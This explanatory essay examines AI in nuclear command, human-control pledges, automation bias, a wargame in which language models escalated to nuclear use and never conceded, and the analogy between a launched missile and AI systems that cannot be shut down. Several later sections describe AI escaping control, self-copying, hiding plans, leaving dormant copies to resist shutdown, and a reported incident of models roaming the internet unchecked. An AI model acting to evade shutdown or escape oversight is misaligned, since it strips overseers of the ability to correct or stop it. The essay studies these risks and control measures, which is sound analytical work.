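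AI could also help plan strikes. General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. As far as the public record shows, no language model writes strike options for the president. Older software already helps planners match weapons to targets, and a learned model might rewrite a plan much faster in a crisis. Its mistakes could be hard to notice. If it underestimated the civilian deaths from a strike, the lawyers and the president would use the wrong number to judge whether the strike was proportionate. It might also leave out the option of waiting.

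Companies already use machine learning to spot intruders on ordinary networks, but little is public about its use in nuclear command. A model that missed an intruder might let a forged message through, and a false alarm might block a genuine message, including an order to cancel a strike.

No government has announced a plan to let AI make the decision to launch. Even Russia's Perimeter system, by the best account, leaves the last step to duty officers. If an AI system had the power to order a launch, people would lose their last chance to catch errors made at earlier stages.

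### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Israel and North Korea are not on its list. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definitions, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until a person has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, which otherwise operates on its own.

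| Country | Statement | What it reserves for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France | Joint paper, August 2022 | Control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A place in the loop, in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
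| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Support for human control over decisions on nuclear use |

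The Western wording is the broadest because it covers informing a decision as well as the decision itself. But it requires only human control and involvement in informing the decision, and an officer who reads a machine's threat assessment and passes it up the chain of command counts as involved.

The Pentagon restated in February 2026 that a human would stay in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress had already put a related principle into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section also covers how the weapons work and how messages from commanders are validated. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, still gives this section as Congress's position.

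Section 1638 is a weak safeguard for the decision itself. It states a policy without prohibiting any particular system, and the "human actions" it protects are those of the people who carry out the order, such as crews turning keys. In 2023, Senator Markey and Representative Lieu, who also sponsor the bill on first use, proposed a firmer rule that would ban spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. Congress has not passed the proposal.

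The Chinese and American presidents returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the 2024 statement. However, Bessent's reported remarks don't mention nuclear weapons, and requiring human involvement is a weaker commitment than requiring human control.

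### Why states that had pledged human control voted against it

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and asked them to explain, voluntarily and within the limits of national security, how they put this into practice. The resolution is not legally binding.

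The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, repeated the three countries' pledge of human control almost word for word in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). It also objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The text supports this objection, since the only benefits it mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification, and it lists none for warning or command.

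Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, according to RSIS. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out AI risks beyond the command system and ignored differences in how states run and disclose their arrangements. The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, warning of a "global governance regime" for AI, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

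Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate votes on two paragraphs, one describing AI's technical failings, including made-up outputs and biased data, and the other putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. It lists no separate vote on the paragraph demanding human control, which suggests that opponents minded that paragraph less than the other two.

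That demand goes further than the Western pledge, though. The three countries had promised human control over actions critical to a decision on nuclear use, while the Assembly demanded it over the command systems as a whole, which might include a great deal of routine software. RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones.

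In the Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026, India supported the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a conference on 4 December, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

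### How a person in the loop can lose control

A president who sees only a machine's summary can still say no, but may have no grounds for doing so. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the mistake by comparing separate sources of data and seeing that they didn't agree. A model that merges satellite and radar data into a single picture could prevent that comparison, and if the same model interprets both kinds of data, one fault can corrupt both.

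People also tend to accept an automated aid's output even when better evidence is in front of them, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and half worked without one. All could see gauges that were always correct.

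The aid was usually right. When it missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. If officers in a warning centre behaved the same way, they would stop only about one in three of a machine's false reports.

The same researchers had already found similar errors among professional airline pilots, so officers may make them too, even though officers are not students and know how much depends on the answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little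 were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most, so a short training course might do more harm than good.

Time pressure makes it harder to check a model's assessment. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto's warning that AI's speed could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. An officer who doubts an assessment has to check the raw data. If the assessment took two seconds and the check takes four minutes, the officer may seem to be causing the delay.

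Sometimes there may be no practical way to check whether a model is reliable. An enemy who tampered with the training data could teach it to ignore a particular threat, and RSIS warns that nobody might notice until a crisis. Ordinary testing can't give much assurance about rare failures. If a system runs for some period without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times per period of that length, on average. To show with that confidence that a model would give a false alarm less than once in 30 years, they would need about 90 years of faultless running. They could replay old sensor recordings much faster than that, but the recordings contain no nuclear attack and may not contain the next odd reflection, like the sunlit clouds that confronted Petrov.

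### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

If a language model advised a leader, its own tendencies in a crisis would be a further problem. At King's College London, Payne (2026) examined these tendencies in *AI Arms and Influence* by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

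Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The models picked from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale hidden from the models, with nuclear signalling starting at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450, threats of strategic attack at 850, and all-out war at 1,000.

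The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident or a disobeyed order. Only the side whose action was replaced knew about it. Such replacements happened at least once in 86% of the games.

Each model appeared 14 times, if both sides of its game against itself count. The table shows how often each reached the higher levels.

| Model | Tactical use or above | Strategic threat or above | All-out war |
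| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Together the models reached the tactical level, 450 on the scale, in 32 of 42 appearances. This count may overstate how often they used nuclear weapons, because a model that jumped straight to a strategic threat would also have passed 450. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but those signals include alerts and posturing, so that figure is not a rate of use.

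All-out war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, respectively, and an accident escalated each choice to all-out war.

Eight of the 30 available actions gave something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest action chosen was a return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of moves. Threats didn't work well, and opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level.

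GPT-5.2 escalated more often when it had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of time and story. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it cautious, and a president deciding how to respond to an incoming missile always has a deadline.

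The tournament is much weaker evidence about how often AI advice would lead a real leader to use nuclear weapons. The models were playing leaders, not advising them, and Payne had given one of the two leaders a taste for risk. Every game produced a winner, which may reward aggression in a way that a real nuclear exchange does not. No people played the same games, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been, though Payne cites earlier work that found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The figures for all-out war also rest on three games, and developers have since released newer models.

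### Fewer false alarms and more minutes

AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. Fausto, who warned about AI's speed, acknowledged that it might help people understand a situation and identify threats more accurately. In the 1995 false alarm over a Norwegian rocket, for example, software that compared every missile track with notices of planned launches might have matched the rocket to the notice that never reached the Russian military, but only if the software had access to the foreign ministry's mail.

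AI could give a president more time to decide by speeding up the steps before the decision. If it cut the assessment and the briefing in the illustrative time budget from three minutes each to one, the president would have 17 minutes instead of 13 to decide how to respond to an ICBM attack. In a submarine attack, where the other steps in the original budget take two minutes longer than the time available, the president would have two minutes to decide. The gain disappears if commanders use the saved minutes to launch sooner.

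Fewer false alarms would help only if people stayed as sceptical as before. In an invented example, a system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days and officers pass 1 in 100 of these on to the president, so a false alarm reaches the president about once in 274 years. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer and the officers didn't change, the interval would grow to 2,740 years. But officers who had learned to trust the better system might pass on 1 in 5, and the interval would fall to 137 years, half what it was before the improvement. Growing trust can quickly cancel out a gain in accuracy, especially since officers who see few false alarms get little practice in recognising one.

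AI might also increase the pressure to launch early. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the research institute RAND argued in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that a country could fear that its opponent's AI had found its mobile missiles. Its leader would then have much the same reason to fire on warning as a leader who relies on missiles in silos, even if the AI couldn't find the mobile missiles.

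### Making human control checkable

A government can keep its promise of human control without changing much, because almost any launch procedure involves a person at some stage. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that would turn this principle into operational safeguards.

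The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants each nuclear-armed state to start with its own *fail-safe review* of its weapons, warning systems and command links. Reviewers look for ways an accident, a hacker or a false warning could lead to nuclear use, and the government then fixes what they find. The precedent is Jeane Kirkpatrick's review of the early 1990s, and Congress ordered a new American review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Such a review could trace every point at which a machine-learning model affects what a president sees. A government can carry it out without negotiating or revealing anything, which makes it easier to accept but means it does little to reassure a rival.

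A government that wanted to go beyond a general promise would need tests that it could fail. It could keep one warning channel free of learned software, so that officers could always check the model's output against an independent source. Government inspectors could verify this by tracing the data from the sensor to the screen. The government could also require the system to show the president the assessment's confidence level and which sensors disagreed, and then check in exercises that this information reached the president.

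A command could also test its officers by inserting wrong AI assessments into surprise exercises and counting how often the officers accept them. To be 95% confident that officers accept fewer than 1 in 20, it would need 59 exercises in a row without a failure, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. A command that runs exercises often could do that within a few years, whereas measuring a very low false-alarm rate in the model would take decades. Officers who expected a trick would do better in an exercise than in a real crisis, so even a perfect score would somewhat overstate how well they would do in a crisis.

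Checking another country's promise is much harder. Satellites can count silos, but they can't show what software runs in a command post, and the owner could change that software overnight. Governments could still show each other their procedures, exchange results from exercises, or report false alarms caused by an AI system. The 1971 Accidents Agreement, to which China is not a party, gives the United States and Russia a basis for such reports. Article 3 requires each to notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war.

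All three may soon have a chance to discuss it. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). UNIDIR has also opened a centre on AI and security with money from all five major nuclear powers, ETV Bharat reports, and in October it planned to launch a forum there on military AI.

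## The launched missile as an argument about AI

Sixty-five years before the UN General Assembly voted on the subject, Norbert Wiener was worried that machines might start a nuclear war. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in the journal Science, began as a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. One of its main examples was a type of checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

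Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a "push-button war". Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

In the article's best-known warning, Wiener wrote that when a machine handles data faster than its operators can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, conflates this warning with the push-button war, but Wiener meant it for any fast machine. Wiener's push-button machine decides whether to launch, and he did not discuss a missile that has already been launched.

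### More than a switch

Wiener argued that people need information as well as a switch. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because he can't feel their position. In the same way, an operator with a working off switch may see no reason to press it until the damage is done.

The machine doesn't have to be fast. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output. Its owner could shut it down on any day, but goes bankrupt because they learn six months late that nobody is buying the bottles.

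Wiener also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then doesn't know the spell that stops it. The apprentice knows very well that something is wrong. If he had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might drown first. So people can stop a machine only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

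The owner of an ICBM launched by mistake has no device today for destroying it in flight. In the earlier illustration of a destruct link, the owner needed nine minutes for all three steps, well within the thirty-minute flight.

A recent AI incident may have had the opposite problem. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI's most powerful models broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". An ICBM's flight lasts about 30 minutes. If "unchecked" means that nobody had noticed, a kill switch would not have helped until somebody did.

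In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained that people usually avoid such disasters by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

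### The argument and its premises

Put as an argument, the comparison between a launched missile and an AI system runs like this:

1. Some systems act faster than people can judge what they are doing.
2. Once such a system has started, nobody can stop it in time.
3. People must therefore secure control before they start it.

Wiener made a similar argument in 1960. He wrote that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

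The missile is an imperfect fit for the argument, because people can sometimes judge a situation in less time than an ICBM takes to reach its target. Officers dismissed the false alarm of November 1979 in six to eight minutes, which would have left more than 20 minutes of an ICBM's flight. A submarine-launched missile allows much less time.

The owner of a ballistic missile can't stop it after launch, mainly because owners chose not to fit a receiver for a stop order. Nobody can stop a slow cruise missile either, for the same reason.

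"Securing control before the start" can mean getting the decision exactly right, because there will be no second chance, or building in a second chance beforehand, as the Air Force did with its bombers. Someone who argues from the missile that the first attempt must be perfect overlooks the possibility of building one that can be stopped after launch.

For AI systems, the premises hold in some cases and not in others. A model can produce an answer in seconds, and the Pentagon's hypothetical missile left 90 seconds for a response. Harms that require the system to break into computers, move money or persuade people take much longer. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some incidents could unfold faster than people make decisions, for instance if many AI systems react to one another and use up electricity or money before anyone can step in.

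Whether anyone can stop an AI system depends on where it is running. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers. Gruetzemacher builds on the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The definition covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Regaining control of the missile is clearly impossible, while much of the argument about AI is over how costly a shutdown would be and who would pay.

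A fair chance that a later attempt to stop an AI will fail is reason enough to prepare beforehand, even if stopping it may be possible. People fit smoke alarms for the same reason, though their houses will probably never burn.

### Against "just turn it off"

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut whether they could simply unplug an AI system that got too dangerous. His answer became the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which lists six properties that make any system hard to shut down. It sets aside whether an AI system would want to avoid shutdown. The last column of the table below applies the six properties to a ballistic missile.

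| Property | Why it makes a system hard to unplug | Does a missile in flight have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapidity | The harm comes before anyone can react | Yes |
| Imperceptibility | People notice its power or purpose too late | No, satellites can detect the launch |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | Partly: it needs nothing from the ground, but one explosion can destroy it |
| Dependence | Stopping it would damage things that people rely on | No |
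| Defence | It can resist, by force, hacking or persuasion | Only with decoys and planned manoeuvres |
| Expansionism | It grows or copies itself | No |

The missile clearly has only one of the six properties, yet its owner cannot stop it. This supports Sourbut's remark that a system doesn't need all of them. It also points to the lack of any channel for receiving an order, a property missing from his list, which he calls incomplete.

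Several of the properties come from ordinary good engineering. Software engineers try to remove single points of failure, and Sourbut notes that they explicitly plan for somebody cutting the power to some of their machines. These precautions keep a service running through an accident, but they can also make it harder to shut down on purpose.

Growth is especially hard to deal with because it looks harmless at first. Suppose an AI system makes one unauthorised copy of itself and the number of copies doubles every 12 hours. After five days there are 1,024. If people notice then and take two days to agree on a response, they face 16,384. If they had noticed two days earlier, when there were 64, the same delay would have left them with 1,024.

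Sourbut expects dependence to cause trouble soonest, because people who rely on a system for their income, or have grown attached to it, will resist turning it off. He asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" would be. A launched missile has one owner, and everybody except perhaps a rogue crew would want a mistaken launch stopped, but an AI system may have a developer, a cloud provider, millions of users and several governments, and some of them may think it's working well.

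Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that companies don't like to switch off a source of revenue and have explained away signs of trouble before. They add that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it had copies running elsewhere, perhaps in "the datacenter of some rogue state". The point about revenue applies to companies today, but the point about hiding depends on an AI that is much more capable than its operators and has a reason to escape.

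An essay in Nautilus, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, says that with many copies in the cloud, "it wouldn't be clear what exactly to unplug". A 2026 Vox article notes that current models already run across several data centres, so stopping a rogue one might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. But even if the copies are spread out, a company that controls all of them can order them all to stop. A copy is harder to stop if it is on a computer whose owner doesn't know about it or won't cooperate.

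Yudkowsky and Soares make their case without comparing AI to a missile. The comparison would add a real example of a machine that its makers can't turn off, which refutes the general belief that people can always switch off what they have built. The example doesn't show that an AI system is also impossible to turn off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them.

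### Weights that nobody can take back

The closest match to a launch may be a company publishing a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that released weights "cannot be recalled", and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls a downloaded model "impossible to retract", though neither passage mentions missiles.

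Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 people have downloaded a model and that each copy has a 99% chance of deletion, independently of the others. About ten copies would be left on average, and the chance that every copy disappears is

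0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or roughly 1 in 23,000. Anyone who has one of the remaining copies can make more.

The developer also loses the ability to correct mistakes. A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for all users at once, but it can't make people update a file they have downloaded or see what they do with it. Some developers put a watermark in a model's output or a fingerprint in the model itself so that others can trace it, but these signals are hard to preserve once people can alter the weights. Users can also remove the model's safeguards quite cheaply by retraining it on harmful examples.

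A model on a disk, though, does nothing until somebody runs it, while a launched missile is already on its way to a target. Most people who run a model have harmless reasons. They adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, keep medical or legal data on their own machines, and find flaws that the developer missed. Publishing the weights of a weak model may do far more good than harm, whereas nobody benefits from a missile launched by mistake. A missile is also used up when it lands, but a published model may still be available decades later to people its developer didn't foresee.

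One way to judge a release is by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This avoids attributing to a new model harm that people could do without it. But small increases compound. If each of 20 releases raised the overall risk by 2%, which might look acceptable each time, the total would rise by about 49% (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49).

Because nobody can reverse a release, most of the useful precautions come before it. A developer can give outside auditors full access, test the model with its safeguards removed, and release it to gradually larger groups. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

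Theft of a model's weights resembles an unauthorised launch, because the weights get out without the owner deciding to release them and possibly without any of these precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but noted research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

### Handing over a fast decision

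Wiener himself wrote about nuclear war more literally, as something a machine might start rather than as a metaphor for AI. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States was "toying with the idea" of letting learning machines choose the moment to push the atomic button. People would be unable to follow the machine's decision or reverse the launch.

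Wiener also suspected that officials might welcome the machine because it would relieve them of responsibility for a terrible decision. He wrote that people already pass such responsibility to chance or to their superiors, and that a machine they don't fully understand would serve just as well because it seems objective.

The Air Force's rules for bombers delegated the decision to take off, which was easy to reverse, but not the order to attack. The same standard could guide which decisions people hand over to AI. The case for keeping a person in charge would then depend less on how fast a decision has to be made than on whether somebody can undo it.

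Speed can even be a reason to let machines shut a system down. For accidents that happen too fast for people to respond, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic *circuit-breakers*, modelled on the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. People can usually reset a circuit-breaker that trips needlessly, but they can't undo a launch that a machine orders by mistake. The difference is smaller when the circuit-breaker shuts down something essential, such as a power grid that keeps hospitals running.

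Wiener considered fail-safe devices necessary but not sufficient. An engineer can make a pump fail harmlessly because they know how pumps fail. Wiener thought the technique had very little value against a danger that nobody had recognised. Positive control, for instance, covered the mistaken take-offs that the Air Force had foreseen, but not a mistaken attack order.

### An instrument or an agent

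Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that AI could be much harder to control than a nuclear weapon. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he describes a nuclear weapon as "an instrument rather than an agent". It can't improve itself, copy itself or resist shutdown. He writes that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people in every field, could do all three, and he wants governments to prohibit it.

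A missile's guidance system corrects errors in its path, but it doesn't work against its owner. An engineer who has tested a destruct signal on one missile has good reason to expect it to work on the next. A test doesn't justify the same confidence in a system that can learn about it, since the system might accept a shutdown in the laboratory and avoid one elsewhere. An incident with such a system may also have no obvious end, whereas a missile incident ends when the warhead is destroyed. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and restart once people relaxed.

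Browne's forecast is about AI systems that don't yet exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that today's systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and that researchers have studied abilities such as copying themselves and resisting shutdown. It describes this as evidence about separate components, not proof that current systems can cause a full loss of control. It adds that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing a highly independent AI system, which wouldn't have to escape.

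Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program Wiener admired, rejected the idea that a machine could have aims of its own. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in Science in September 1960, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer set. In later comments on Wiener's work, Samuel wrote of an "obsession" with the dangers of automation, though he found Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery* mostly level-headed.

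Wiener's warning didn't rest on machines having a will, and Samuel was right that it shouldn't. The program in the bottle factory has no will and does exactly what the owner asked. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in is less convincing for systems that learn, because the people who train a system may not know what it has learned. Whether an AI system "really" has aims matters less here than whether it reacts to attempts to stop it, which a missile does not do.

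### What an AI system needs to keep running

In other ways an AI system is much easier to interfere with than a missile. A ballistic missile needs no outside support after its engines burn out, whereas an AI system needs chips, electricity and usually a network for as long as it runs. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an out-of-control system would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. To keep operating worldwide, the system would need all five, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region.

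People could try to stop an AI system at several points. They might isolate a few machines, then cut off a network or deny the system computing power, and as a last resort shut down a power grid. If one measure fails, they may still have time to try another. The owner of a launched ICBM has no way to stop it during its flight, which lasts half an hour at most.

Gruetzemacher warns that the larger measures could break supply chains by shutting down digital infrastructure, and could endanger people who depend on medical equipment by cutting off power. He therefore wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power, which would save lives during a shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one.

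*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, examines three extreme responses to an AI system that has spread around the world. These are shutting down the global internet, sending out specialised AI tools against the system, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth, which would burn out electronics over a wide area. The usual way to produce such a pulse is to explode a nuclear weapon in space, so people who couldn't switch off an AI system might launch a missile to stop it, and they would be unable to recall that missile.

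People might also have more time to respond to a rogue AI than to a launched missile, though nobody knows how much. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. The participants played the US government's most senior security officials, who had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. The scenario assumed they would have time to meet, which a president facing a submarine-launched missile might not have. An exercise can't show that a real AI incident would leave that much time.

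An AI agent has aims, so people might be able to deter it, which they cannot do with a missile. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system planning to seize control might be deterred if people had strong defences and credible ways to contain it, because it would be less sure of success. This is speculative, since it assumes that the system weighs risks much as a cautious government would.

A missile or an AI system may be hard to stop because of choices its makers made earlier. An AI company has reason to worry that a hacker or competitor could misuse a stop mechanism, much as the Air Force worried about destruct codes. But for most AI services, a needless shutdown would cost money and cause inconvenience, while a stolen destruct code might leave a country without its deterrent. The military's main objection to a stop mechanism is therefore weaker for AI today. It will get stronger if hospitals,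 banks and armies can no longer function without AI systems.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some researchers think nuclear weapons are the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) treats the differences as more important than the similarities. A country that transfers nuclear technology has to move reactors, fuel and scientists, which intelligence agencies can notice, but almost nothing can stop an openly released AI model from spreading. There is no clear line between peaceful and harmful AI like the one between running a power reactor and enriching uranium for a bomb. Governments also have less control over who builds AI. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two.

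These objections are strong against copying the treaties and agencies that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but weaker against the narrower comparison with a missile in flight. AI's many peaceful uses make a running system harder to stop only because more people will depend on it. The number of developers matters more, because nobody can withhold permission from every company that might release a model, as a US president can withhold a launch order from every American missile.

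Sophia Hatz defends the broader nuclear comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that authors often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. It gives them precise terms for rivalry and deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. For example, she cites Sastry and colleagues' view that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel, which may weaken any policy that tries to control AI only through its chips.

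Her argument works well as a warning about design, because the missile shows what can happen when engineers spend decades making sure a system will start and its owners refuse to include a way to stop it. But we can't use missiles to estimate how likely an AI system is to escape control or how quickly it would do so, so the argument works badly as a forecast.

The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its main guide, though it concedes that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly. One reason it gives is that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, so the comparison helps them grasp the stakes quickly. But that familiarity can also mislead readers, who may picture a missile and assume that everything happens within half an hour and that one leader gives the order.

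Some people who compare AI with nuclear weapons want an AI version of the locks that prevent unauthorized use, not of a mechanism for stopping a launched weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who said that the United States and its competitors need to find "the permissive action link for AI". He meant a safety technology that each country would want its rivals to use, as the United States did when it shared information about such locks with the Soviet Union. A permissive action link works only before launch, so a close AI equivalent would control who can start a system but could not stop one already running. Sharing it might also be difficult. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that more complex safety technologies require more trust between the two sides, because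 explaining how they work can expose secrets.

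## Ways to stop autonomous weapons and AI systems

Many non-nuclear weapons can be stopped after they are fired or planted, either because the operator can order them to stop or because they disarm themselves when nobody controls them any more.

Rules for self-disarming weapons are older than the ballistic missile. Loose mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant ships after the fighting ended, and in 1907 governments meeting in The Hague agreed a convention on sea mines. The convention requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. Loss of control disarms the weapon without anyone sending a signal, much as the bombers of 1958 turned home when they heard nothing by radio. An anchored mine can stay live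 while it remains anchored, though, and the convention leaves the state that laid it to clear it after the war.

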